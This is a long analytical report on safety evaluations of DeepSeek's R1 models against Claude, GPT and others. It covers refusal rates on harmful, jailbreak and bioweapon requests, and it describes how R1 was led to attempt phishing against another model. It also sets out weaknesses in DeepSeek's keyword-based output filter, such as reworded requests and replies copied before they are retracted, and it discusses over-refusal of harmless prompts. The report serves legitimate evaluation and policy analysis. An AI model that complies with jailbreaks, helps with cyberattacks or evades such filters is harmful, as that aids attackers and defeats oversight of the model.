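| *FlagEval Findings Report* | 120 modelled on HarmBench | Not stated | R1-0528 | DeepSeek and other hosts | Language model with a rubric | 30% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 5,694 from AIR-Bench | English | Full | Not stated | GPT-4o | 48% |
| Ying and colleagues | The same 3,100 | English | Full | Not stated | GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B | 54–69% |
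| Zhou and colleagues | 377 on cyberattacks | English | Full | Not stated | GPT-4o | 93% |

The choice of requests probably affects the results most. *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the distilled 32-billion-parameter R1 with the same settings throughout. The model complied fully with 69.0% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which tests whether models can tell dangerous requests from innocent ones that sound similar, and with 49.8% of harmful prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. The *Thoughtology* results vary even more within a single test, from 5% on harassment to 59% on misinformation, so a tester could change R1's overall score a lot just by changing the mix of categories.

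The tests also used different grading standards. Zhou and colleagues counted a reply as safe only if it contained nothing that helped with the harmful request, a strict rule that raises the rate of unsafe replies. FlagEval's rubric considers how specific and convincing an answer is, so a vague answer scores lower. FlagEval and *Thoughtology* also tested different versions of R1, so their matching 30% figures are partly a coincidence.

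R1 gave harmful answers to about 30% of plain requests from the collection that Cisco used, compared with 100% in Cisco's own test. Cisco's jailbreaks probably account for much of the difference, although the two teams also graded differently. The results for plain requests don't support the impression that R1 would answer nearly any harmful request however it was worded.

Cybersecurity is the exception. R1 helped with 93% of the cyberattack requests, and when Zhou and colleagues told it to trick another model through a series of phishing messages, it tried in all 200 conversations. Other open-weight models were not much better. V3 helped with 85% of the cyberattack requests and attempted the phishing in 100% of conversations, while Llama 3.3 helped with 73% and attempted it in 96%. The hosted o3-mini helped with only 19% and attempted the phishing in 5%.

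Hosted models do not always refuse more often than R1. In FlagEval's test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 32.5% overall, slightly above R1-0528. On the 20 chemical and biological requests, it scored 60% and R1-0528 scored 40%, a difference of four answers. Grok-3-mini-beta scored 50.0% overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 and every version of GPT-5 stayed below 6% with their reasoning switched on. Switching to R1 would therefore have helped a Claude user with a plain harmful question a good deal, but apparently not a Gemini 2.5 Flash user.

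### Reasoning training as a cause

*Thoughtology* raises the question of whether training a model to reason makes it less safe, based on the gap between R1 and V3. On the HarmBench requests, R1 gave 60 harmful answers and V3 gave 36. Half of this difference comes from chemical and biological requests, where R1 gave 13 harmful answers and V3 gave one. On the other 172 requests, R1 gave 47 and V3 gave 35, a difference that could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good evidence that R1 was less cautious about chemistry and biology, but much weaker evidence that it was less cautious in general.

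Other comparisons of R1 and V3 disagree about which is safer. Ying and colleagues found R1 less safe in both languages, and DeepSeek's own tests in *DeepSeek-R1* found over 20% of its replies unsafe without a filter, against about 15% for V3. But V3 did worse on AIR-Bench, with 61% unsafe replies to R1's 48%. FlagEval found almost no difference between the updated versions, at 30.0% for R1-0528 and 30.8% for V3. In one half of a benchmark run by China Unicom, R1 refused more of the risky questions than V3 (68% against 60%), but in the other half it was worse at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions (71% correct against 84%).

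Even a consistent gap would not show that reasoning training was to blame, because R1 was not made by retraining the V3 chat model. *Thoughtology* explains that DeepSeek started from V3-base, the raw network before anyone had trained it to act as an assistant. DeepSeek trained a first reasoning model from it, used that model to produce examples, and then went back to V3-base and trained the final R1 on them. The V3 chat model was trained separately from the same base, so R1 did not start out with V3's refusals and then lose them.

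A better test would compare one model before and after reasoning training. The distilled 70-billion-parameter R1 comes fairly close to allowing this, since DeepSeek made it from Llama 3.3. Zhou and colleagues found it less safe than the original Llama on all four of their sets of harmful requests, with 54% unsafe replies against 47% on AIR-Bench. But they note that in earlier research, further training of almost any kind could weaken a model's refusals, so the content of R1's reasoning may have had little to do with the difference. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested the same pair on China Unicom's benchmark and got the opposite result. The distilled model's harm rate was 3.5%, against 6.9% for Llama, and it refused slightly more often.

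Some newer models allow another comparison, because users can switch their reasoning on and off. In FlagEval's tests, turning reasoning on raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 18.3% to 32.5% and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from 12.5% to 30.0%, but slightly lowered those of DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Like Cisco's result for Grok 4.1 Fast, these results are only weak evidence about the effect of reasoning training.

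Attempts to repair the models provide the best evidence that reasoning and refusal can coexist. In every case FlagEval analysed, R1's reasoning identified the request as controversial, yet about a third of the answers still contained enough detail to be potentially harmful. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues built on this ability to recognise risk by instructing R1 to refuse whenever its reasoning identified a clear one. They collected 15,000 of the resulting refusals and trained the distilled models on them. The 32-billion-parameter model's score on 313 plain harmful requests, where 0 is best and 1 is worst, fell from 0.25 to 0.00. Its average on five general benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, science and coding, barely changed, from 69.7 to 70.3. However, it also refused 19% of harmless prompts that merely sounded dangerous, up from 5%. The training took only one pass through a fairly small set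 of examples, which suggests that DeepSeek could have made its distilled models refuse far more often without giving up their reasoning ability.

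## DeepSeek's own safety report and the filter on its service

DeepSeek's own published safety tests of R1 produced some results as bad as the worst that outside testers found. R1 gave unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts 85.9% of the time. A filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service cut this to 4.3%, but people who download the weights do not get the filter.

The tests appear in the supplement to a revised, peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek added clarifications about safety in response to the reviewers. DeepSeek collected some of the scores in April 2025, three months after R1's release, so those scores do not show what it had tested before it released the weights.

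DeepSeek acknowledges in the ethics statement of *DeepSeek-R1* that jailbreaks can get the model to produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. It also warns that further training can weaken the model's protections. It rates the model's safety as "moderate" on its own, comparable to the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and "superior" with the filter.

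### How the filter works

DeepSeek calls the filter a "risk control system". It is separate software that checks each conversation in two steps.

1. After each exchange, the software compares the user's message with a list of keywords. If nothing matches, the reply stands.
2. If something matches, the software sends the message and R1's reply to DeepSeek-V3, along with a prompt that sets out 11 safety standards. V3 analyses the reply and lists any standards it breaks, and the system then decides whether to retract it.

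One of the standards forbids advice on illegal activities, including hacking and making weapons, drugs or "controlled biochemicals". Others have less to do with danger and rule out harsh mockery, lottery predictions and instructions for getting round network restrictions. Another requires replies to follow local laws and policies, which may be why Meyer saw the online R1 delete its account of Tiananmen.

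The design has two apparent weaknesses. The first step checks only the user's message for listed keywords, so a harmful request that avoids them would never reach V3. The review also happens after R1 has replied. In Meyer's example, the text appeared on the screen before it vanished, so a quick user could have copied it. DeepSeek's tests presumably count a retracted reply as a rejection, even if the user had time to read it.

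The filter is not part of R1's weights. DeepSeek published the review prompt but not the keyword list, so another company that hosts R1 would have to write its own list to build a similar filter. Someone who runs R1 at home has no reason to filter their own requests. The paper places the filter in the "official DeepSeek services" but does not specify whether these include the paid developer API.

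### Results on public benchmarks

DeepSeek reports scores on six public safety benchmarks. It took four from HELM, an independent evaluation platform, and ran the other two itself. On five of the six, R1 scored between 94.8% and 97.5%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1 and GPT-4o. One of these five measures social bias, and another partly tests whether a model refuses harmless questions, so high scores on those two are little evidence of how R1 handles hazardous requests.

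HarmBench was the exception. Without the filter, 65.0% of R1's replies were unsafe, compared with 27.3% for GPT-4o and 16.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With the filter, R1's rate was 10.7%, the lowest of the four. Of the six benchmarks, DeepSeek gives separate scores with and without the filter only for HarmBench. To get an average of 85.9% for the model alone, it reuses its scores on the other five unchanged.

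DeepSeek attributes R1's poor HarmBench result to copyright requests, such as requests for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World", but these can't explain all the failures. The published percentages all fit a test of 300 requests, which would mean that R1 failed 195. HarmBench has only 100 copyright requests, so even if R1 failed all of them, it would also have failed at least 95 other requests, nearly half of the rest.

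DeepSeek reports that R1's unsafe rate falls from 65.0% to 42.0% when the reasoning is hidden, apparently from the grader, so in many cases the harmful material was in the reasoning and not in the final answer. Anyone running the weights can read the reasoning, so the higher figure is the relevant one for them. The lower figure is easier to reconcile with the 30% that *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found on HarmBench's 200 short requests. If DeepSeek used those 200 plus the 100 on copyright, 66 failures on the copyright requests would account for the difference. But the graders also differed. DeepSeek used GPT-4o after finding a grader based on the small Llama 2 13B model unreliable.

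### Results on DeepSeek's own questions

DeepSeek also wrote its own test. It covers 28 topics, with 20 questions on each in Chinese and the same 20 in English:

28 × 20 × 2 = 1,120 questions

A later version of GPT-4o sorted the replies into three groups. A safe reply engages with the question, acknowledges the ethical problem and cautions the user. An unsafe reply breaks ethical or safety standards. A rejection is a bare refusal, from either the model or a filter. DeepSeek reports that GPT-4o's labels matched human judgments on more than 95% of a sample.

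For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek assembled 2,232 jailbreak templates and attached them at random to the same questions.

| Model | Unsafe, plain | Rejected, plain | Unsafe, jailbreak | Rejected, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
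| DeepSeek-V3, no filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3, filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1, filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

The figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies apply, so comparing them with R1 without its filter is a poor way to judge how well each company trained its model to refuse. But it is the right comparison for someone choosing between a hosted model and downloaded weights, because it reflects what they would get from each.

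Out of 1,120 replies to plain questions, R1 without the filter gave 36 more unsafe ones than GPT-4o. This difference could be due to chance, so the result supports DeepSeek's "comparable" rating.

DeepSeek also concludes that R1 does "exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. This holds only with the filter on, when 6.6% of R1's replies were unsafe. With the filter off, the rate was 28.9%, the highest of any model in the comparison, against 22.5% for GPT-4o and 14.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

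On plain questions, the filter lowered R1's unsafe rate by 16.7 percentage points but raised its rejection rate by 21.7 points. This implies that it retracted about five safe replies for every 100 questions.

### Fifty other languages

DeepSeek translated its questions into 50 more languages, giving 9,330 in all, and scored each model on a points system. A safe reply earned five points, a rejection four and an unsafe reply none, so as a percentage of the maximum

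score = % safe + 0.8 × % rejected

R1 scored 74.2% without the filter, close to GPT-4o's 75.2%. With the filter it scored 85.9%, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1's unfiltered scores ranged from 66.8% in Vietnamese to 84.1% in Urdu, and GPT-4o's fell to 51.0% in Tibetan. The filter raised R1's score in every language, from 6 points in Khmer to 18 in Bengali, so it evidently works outside Chinese and English.

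These scores probably make R1 look safer than it was compared with GPT-4o, because a model loses points for refusing. GPT-4o rejected three times as many of the original questions as R1. If it also refused more often in the other languages, its share of unsafe replies was lower than R1's by more than the one point separating their scores.

The 50 languages do not include Chinese or English, for which DeepSeek published only combined results. Ying and colleagues found R1 much more likely to give unsafe replies in English than in Chinese, so DeepSeek's 25.2% may be the average of a low rate in Chinese and a much higher one in English. That figure could be much too low for an English speaker who downloads the weights.

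### Jailbreaks and the "moderate" rating

The jailbreak results don't fit the rating. Under jailbreaks, R1 without the filter gave unsafe replies almost three times as often as GPT-4o, and it was the only model that refused less often with jailbreaks than without them. On the points system that DeepSeek used for its language tests, GPT-4o would score 58% under jailbreaks and R1 would score about 14%.

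Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe replies to jailbreak prompts 85.9% of the time, compared with 36.4% for V3. DeepSeek says open-weight models are more exposed to jailbreaks because people who run them locally have no filter, but this explains little of R1's rate, since V3 was also tested without one. R1 itself was much easier to jailbreak, at least with these templates. Outside evidence on this is mixed, and the two models were much closer in *Thoughtology*'s jailbreak test.

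DeepSeek's figures are consistent with Cisco's, even though Cisco found R1 and GPT-4o much closer together, at 100% and 86%. DeepSeek apparently tried one template per question, while Cisco's program could keep searching. Suppose each attempt on R1 has an 85.9% chance of working and each attempt on GPT-4o a 30.4% chance, independently of the others. After n attempts, the chance of at least one success is

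1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The calculated chance of at least one successful jailbreak in five attempts is 99.99% for R1 and 84% for GPT-4o. The calculation is rough and the two tests used different attacks, so the close match with Cisco's scores is partly luck. GPT-4o's poor score in Cisco's test therefore only weakly supports DeepSeek's claim that the two models are comparable. A determined user could jailbreak either model, but R1 took much less effort.

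Arrieta and colleagues also found a wider gap between R1 and GPT-4o on plain requests than DeepSeek did, though they tested a distilled version of R1. DeepSeek built its test questions to monitor the safety of its own models, so it may have adjusted R1's training in response to similar questions. If so, R1 would do better on DeepSeek's test than on questions its training had not addressed.

The 4.3% rate for the filtered service also warrants some caution. The filter let through a smaller share of unsafe replies under jailbreaks than on plain questions (8.5%), perhaps because jailbreak templates contain telltale phrases that are easy to put on a keyword list. The templates were also fixed in advance. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls the safety evaluation "very thorough" but objects that "it is all static testing", whereas real attackers look for new ways in. An attacker who reworded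 a request to avoid keywords might get past the filter more often, but DeepSeek did not test this.

### What DeepSeek did not test

DeepSeek's safety report measures how often R1's replies were unsafe, but it does not test for dangerous capabilities, such as whether R1 could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The report says that better reasoning makes R1's harmful plans more workable, but it offers no experiment to support this claim about capability.

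The choice of topics also limits what the tests show about hazardous requests. Twelve of the 28 topics cover discrimination or ethics in family life, marriage, education and work. Drugs and cybercrime have one topic each, with 40 questions per topic. No topic is devoted to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although some questions on violence or national security may touch on them. DeepSeek published results only for four broad groups of topics, so its figures can't be checked against Zhou and colleagues' finding that R1 helped with 93% of cyberattack requests.

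DeepSeek did not measure how much R1's refusals weaken after further training. It also left the six distilled models out of its safety tests, though they are the ones most likely to be on ordinary computers.

DeepSeek's public statements don't suggest that it removed dangerous material from R1's training data, which might have reduced the risk. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a research centre that grades AI companies on disclosure, quotes the company as saying it screens out hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and material that may infringe copyright. The list does not mention weapons or hazardous biology.

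The *South China Morning Post*, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek completed an evaluation of "frontier" risks but did not publish it, according to Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*. The report does not give the evaluation's scope or timing. Sarah Sun, who runs a Singapore nonprofit on AI governance, contrasted DeepSeek with OpenAI and Anthropic, which regularly publish risk assessments. Chang and Hsiao write that Chinese companies tend to keep such findings private because regulators and investors would be reluctant to accept a model known to be risky.

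## Anthropic's bioweapons tests

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, ran the kind of biological weapons tests that DeepSeek's safety report left out. It described the results in four public statements during 2025. Its best-known claim is that R1 would answer almost anything about biological weapons. In the only refusal test with published figures, R1-0528 refused 4 of 24 questions about biological weapons, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. Anthropic also found that R1 was much worse than Claude at most of the biological tasks in its tests.

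### From "no blocks" to published figures

Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other the company had tested, because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing this information. He gave no figures and did not name the version, but it was most likely the original R1, since R1-0528 came out more than three months later.

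In the same answer, Amodei said that the models then available were not "literally dangerous in this way", though models might be later that year or the next. Earlier in the interview, he had argued that a model's power is the most important thing about it, and that a weak model is not a concern even if its developer releases the weights. On that view, R1's willingness to answer was mainly a warning about DeepSeek's future models.

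A month later, Anthropic (2025) made a milder version of the claim in a submission to the White House on the government's planned AI policy. It wrote that R1 had answered "most" questions about making biological weapons, even when they were worded with clearly malicious intent. It also wrote that DeepSeek did not demonstrate "direct national security-relevant capabilities".

The figures came from Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. In June, he gave a House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party a refusal count for R1-0528 and capability scores for both versions of R1 (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). In September, he repeated the refusal count in written answers to committee members and added that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks" (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*).

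### The 24 questions

Anthropic put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization to R1-0528 and two Claude 4 models. Specialists had rated all of the questions as concerning.

| Model | Refused | Answered | 95% interval for the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 (17%) | 20 | 5–37% |
| One Claude 4 model | 13 (54%) | 11 | 33–74% |
| The other Claude 4 model | 12 (50%) | 12 | 29–71% |

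The Claude models therefore answered about half of the questions. R1-0528 answered more, but fewer than twice as many. Representative Haley Stevens later asked Clark about the threat from R1 on the premise that models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark replied with the three counts but did not point out that they contradict her premise.

All three models presumably received the same questions, so the best comparison is question by question, as with Cisco's test. Anthropic did not publish results for individual questions, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the same questions the models refused. If the stricter Claude model refused every question that R1-0528 refused, the two differed on nine questions, all refused only by Claude. If the models were equally cautious, the chance that all nine differences would go the same way is about 0.4% (2 ×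 ½⁹). If none of their refusals overlapped, they differed on 17 questions, with Claude refusing 13 and R1-0528 refusing four. Equally cautious models would produce a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time. For the other Claude model, the corresponding figures are 0.8% and 8%. This is fairly good evidence that R1-0528 was the less cautious model, but 24 questions are too few to show by how much.

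Clark also told the committee that R1-0528 fell significantly below "the expected 50% refusal threshold" for such content. A model that refuses half of such questions would refuse four or fewer out of 24 in less than one test in a thousand, so R1-0528's refusal rate was almost certainly below 50%. But Clark did not explain where the threshold came from, and one of the Claude models that met it would have fallen below it by answering one more question.

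The experts' rating of "concerning" applied only to the questions. Clark gave no grades for the 20 answers from R1-0528 or for the 23 from the two Claude models.

It is also unclear whether filters affected the counts. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes software that monitors conversations with Claude Opus 4 in real time and blocks a narrow class of dangerous information. If the testers switched this software off, an ordinary customer would have received fewer answers from that model than the table shows. Clark did not state whether the team tested R1-0528 using the downloaded weights or DeepSeek's own service, which has a separate filter.

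The May version's four refusals are few, but more than the "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" that Amodei reported for the original R1. Anthropic never published a count for the original, so there is no way to tell whether Amodei exaggerated or DeepSeek made the May version slightly more cautious. Clark described both versions as rarely refusing.

### Other tests of R1's caution on weapons

Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the 24-question test, but in two public tests from the same months, R1 also complied unusually often with requests for help with dangerous science.

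In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 jailbreak prompts on national security and public safety. The team worked at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. For each prompt, an expert wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a reply contained specific harmful content, and three language models answered them by majority vote. A model's risk score is the average share of "yes" answers. R1 scored 78 out of 100 overall, the highest of 26 models, and 77 on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. No Claude model scored above 50 on any of the ten subjects.

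The team refined the prompts mostly against models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which should have made them more effective against those companies' models than against R1, so R1's score is more striking. But only 30 of the prompts concerned biology, and Google's hosted Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a high risk score on those, at 70. The open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored only 23 on the weapons prompts, although it had resisted just two of Cisco's 50 requests. Knight and colleagues also paired each prompt with a harmless question on a similar topic. R1 refused fewer than 1% of these, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model with the lowest risk score, refused 22%.

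*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,000 harmful requests that use technical vocabulary from six sciences, including 500 in biology. R1 gave answers that broke safety policies to 84.9% of the 3,000, compared with 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both rates are probably too high for harmful requests in general, because the team kept only requests that at least one of three small, weakly protected models answered harmfully. This screening less easily explains the gap between R1 and GPT-4.1.

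Earlier tests with plain requests gave lower figures in this area, 46% for R1 in *Thoughtology* and 40% for R1-0528 in FlagEval's test. Graders in those tests looked for harmful content, whereas Anthropic counted every question R1 did not refuse. Anthropic's method would give a higher figure even if R1 behaved the same way.

### What R1 could do when it tried

Anthropic also gave the models a set of tasks related to designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. Clark reported approximate total scores out of 100.

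| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | about 50 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | about 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | over 80 |

R1-0528 did less than half as well as a Claude model released three months earlier, and about a quarter as well as one released the same month. On most of Anthropic's other biodefence tests, it did no better than the company's October 2024 model.

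Clark did not describe the tasks further, but they resemble two in the system card for Claude 4, which describes how Anthropic tested the models. In Anthropic's tasks, a model uses software tools to work through a complex process from start to finish. It has to plan the work, design genetic sequences and write laboratory protocols, and it succeeds only if it completes every part accurately. Anthropic treats a score below 50% as grounds for ruling out a dangerous level of ability, and a score above 80% as a sign that a model needs stronger safeguards. Both R1 scores would fall well below the 50% threshold.

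If these are the same tasks, Clark's figure for Sonnet 4 does not match the system card, which lists scores of 0.55 on the first task and 0.635 on the second. Based on those scores, Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 did not need the stronger safeguards. The larger Claude Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task. Clark may have combined different tests, scored them differently, or mistakenly attributed Opus 4's result to Sonnet 4. Using the system card's figures, R1-0528 would still trail Sonnet 4 by a wide margin, about 33 to 42 points instead of almost 60.

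The conditions may also have favoured Claude. Anthropic studies where its models fail on these tasks and rewrites its prompts to help them do better. Clark did not say whether the team put similar effort into R1. Where possible, the company also tests "helpful-only" versions of Claude, which are not trained to refuse requests, so a Claude score can reflect a model that no customer can use. Testing these versions makes sense for measuring Claude's capabilities, but it is less suitable for working out what a malicious user would lose by using R1 instead of the public version of Claude.

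Even a high score on such tasks would not show that a model could help someone carry out an attack. Anthropic's closest attempt to measure uplift was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A group with only the internet averaged 25% on the graders' scale. A group that also had Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and one with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and every plan contained critical errors. Anthropic expressed the uplift as a ratio:

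uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

The uplift was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4, compared with 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7 in an earlier round. Anthropic considered anything up to 2.8 acceptable. R1 did much worse than Sonnet 3.7 on the pathogen tasks, so its uplift would probably have been lower, but Anthropic has not published an uplift trial of R1.

These trials test planning on paper. Anthropic calls them imperfect proxies for a real attempt, which would also require materials, persistence and practical laboratory skill. A 2024 laboratory pilot found no sign that Claude helped people follow basic protocols, though it had only eight participants and the group without Claude also did surprisingly well.

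The capability results are hard to reconcile with Clark's opening statement to the committee, in which he said that DeepSeek's systems "exhibit the same risks" as Anthropic's but lack the measures to reduce them. R1 did lack many of those measures, but by Anthropic's own figures, it also had much less dangerous capability than Anthropic's systems.

### The six-month estimate

Clark estimated that each version of R1 was about six months behind the leading American models when it came out. The estimate draws on cybersecurity and AI research tasks as well as biology. Clark considered the original R1 roughly comparable to a Claude model released in June 2024, seven months earlier.

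Six months is a meaningful gap because models were improving quickly at these tasks. By Clark's figures, Claude gained at least 30 points on the pathogen tasks in the three months between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, while R1 gained about five in the four months between its two versions.

A single estimate also hides differences between fields. DeepSeek's update helped most with coding. R1-0528 succeeded about 40% of the time in one hacking exercise where R1 had never succeeded. On a task to speed up the training of another AI model, the median improvement rose from 0.4% to 8.5%, though Opus 4 achieved 200%. In biology, R1-0528 mostly did no better than a Claude model from seven months earlier, so the six-month estimate looks slightly too favorable to DeepSeek.

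Clark wrote in September that the original R1 had "temporarily" cut the American lead from 18 months to six. He did not explain how Anthropic arrived at the 18-month figure.

### The questions on which R1 beat Claude

R1's results in biology were weak except on the hardest subset of questions from one test about biological weaponization. Clark reported that both the R1 and Claude models did better than human experts on these questions, and that R1 did better than the newest Claude models. Clark called this "interesting" but did not explain it or publish the scores or the number of questions.

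One possible explanation is that Claude refused some of the questions and received no credit for them. The hardest questions about weapons may well be the ones Claude is most likely to refuse. Refusals interfered with some of Anthropic's other tests. According to Anthropic's system card, Sonnet 4 refused part of one virology task, so the testers used a version derived from it that did not refuse. If they also used such a version for the weaponization questions, refusals cannot explain the result. Comparing the models only on questions they all answered would help settle this, but Anthropic has not published that comparison.

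The result could also be due to chance. Clark may have been referring to a set of 33 questions on biological weapons described in the system card. Experts graded the answers by hand, and Anthropic considers the scores unreliable for that reason. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat the human experts on 17 of the questions, one fewer than each of two older Claude models. A subset of these questions would be very small, so one or two generous grades could change which model scored best.

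Another possible explanation is that R1 knew more about these particular subjects. Anthropic's published results can't rule this out. If true, it would matter more than the other explanations, because a model that is weak at long tasks could still supply a specific piece of knowledge that someone was missing.

### A much smaller gap in OpenAI's tests

In August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI published *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which compared several models on four biology tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. A version of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss that the team had optimised for biology scored about the same on average as o3, one of the company's best hosted models. It scored only three to five points higher than R1-0528 with web browsing. On these tests, then, R1-0528 was close behind o3, which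 was released the month before it.

The difference may come from the type of test. SecureBio's tests ask questions about pathogens, molecular biology and laboratory problems, while Anthropic's pathogen tasks require a long chain of correct steps. Small differences in reliability grow over such a chain. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 93% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete

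0.93²⁰ ≈ 23%

of its attempts. A model that is right 99% of the time will complete 82%. A six-point gap on single steps thus becomes a gap of almost 60 points on the whole task, about the size of the one that Clark reported. The numbers are invented and real tasks allow partial credit, but they show how both companies' results could be correct.

Question-based tests can also stop distinguishing between strong models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models have quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests in this field. Clark argued to Congress that some public tests had made R1-0528 look close to the frontier, but that Anthropic's private tests showed it was not. This problem explains less of OpenAI's result, because the four tests OpenAI used included SecureBio's virology test, which Epoch AI names as an exception.

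OpenAI had its own interest in the comparison because it was deciding whether to release gpt-oss, and the more capable existing open-weight models were, the less risk another would add. Wallace and colleagues cite their results as part of the reason for the release.

### How far to trust Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has not published its weapons questions, the answers or the grading guides. This is reasonable because the material could be dangerous and developers could train their models on published questions. But without it, outsiders can't check whether the questions were fair to R1 or whether the graders treated all the models alike.

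Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, and it used the findings while lobbying. The February interview was largely about limiting China's access to advanced chips, and the submission to the White House and both of Clark's documents asked for tighter export controls. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, by a columnist who disclosed that their partner works at Anthropic, said the company "leans on the specter of DeepSeek" to make its case. OpenAI and Meta did the same in their own submissions. Some Chinese commentators were harsher. One WeChat account quoted in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* warned of people using AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony".

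Some of the findings nevertheless give less cause for alarm. From Amodei's first interview to Clark's last written answer, Anthropic said that R1 lacked seriously dangerous capabilities. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but less than it might seem to, because R1's low scores also suited the company. They made Claude look stronger and fitted Clark's argument that a shortage of chips was holding DeepSeek back.

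The most believable results are the two that Anthropic had no obvious motive to report. Claude answered about half of the questions that experts found concerning, and R1 beat the newest Claude models on the hardest part of one weapons test. A company trying only to make DeepSeek look bad could have left both out, so including them makes it more likely that Clark reported the other figures honestly. It doesn't make up for the small number of questions or the missing details about how Anthropic ran the tests.

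Clark acknowledged that Anthropic has less expertise in national security than the government, and urged Congress to strengthen CAISI so that it could test Chinese models itself. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models later that month.

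## The US government's evaluation of September 2025

On September 30, 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It found that R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI also found that outsiders could more easily make DeepSeek's models act against their users, and that the models were worse at hacking than the best American model.

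### What CAISI compared

CAISI tested the original R1, R1-0528 and DeepSeek's V3.1, which dates from August 2025. It also tested four American models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss. Of these four, only gpt-oss was open-weight. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others privately with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and the other six presumably covered security and political censorship.

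R1 came out about seven months before GPT-5, so any gap between the two partly reflects general progress in the field. The fairest comparisons are between R1-0528 and Opus 4, both released in May 2025, and between V3.1 and OpenAI's models, all released in August.

Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reported that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' APIs. This can only be true of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of the other models tested. CAISI most likely accessed those models through the companies' APIs, as it did in NIST's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

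CAISI's figures for DeepSeek therefore describe the models without the filter on DeepSeek's service and probably overstate what someone could get from its app. The rates for the hosted American models, like those in DeepSeek's own tables, presumably include any filters their developers apply.

### 94% against 8%

R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, so the 94% is DeepSeek's best result. Ticong gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for the American models. NIST's 94% falls just below the first range, perhaps because Ticong's range covers different models or breaks the requests down by subject, but the gap between the DeepSeek and American models is about the same in both accounts.

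The requests covered harmful biology, hacking and other cybercrime. Ticong mentions phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money) and the steps for making malware. The jailbreaks came from public sources, so a user could have copied one without special skill.

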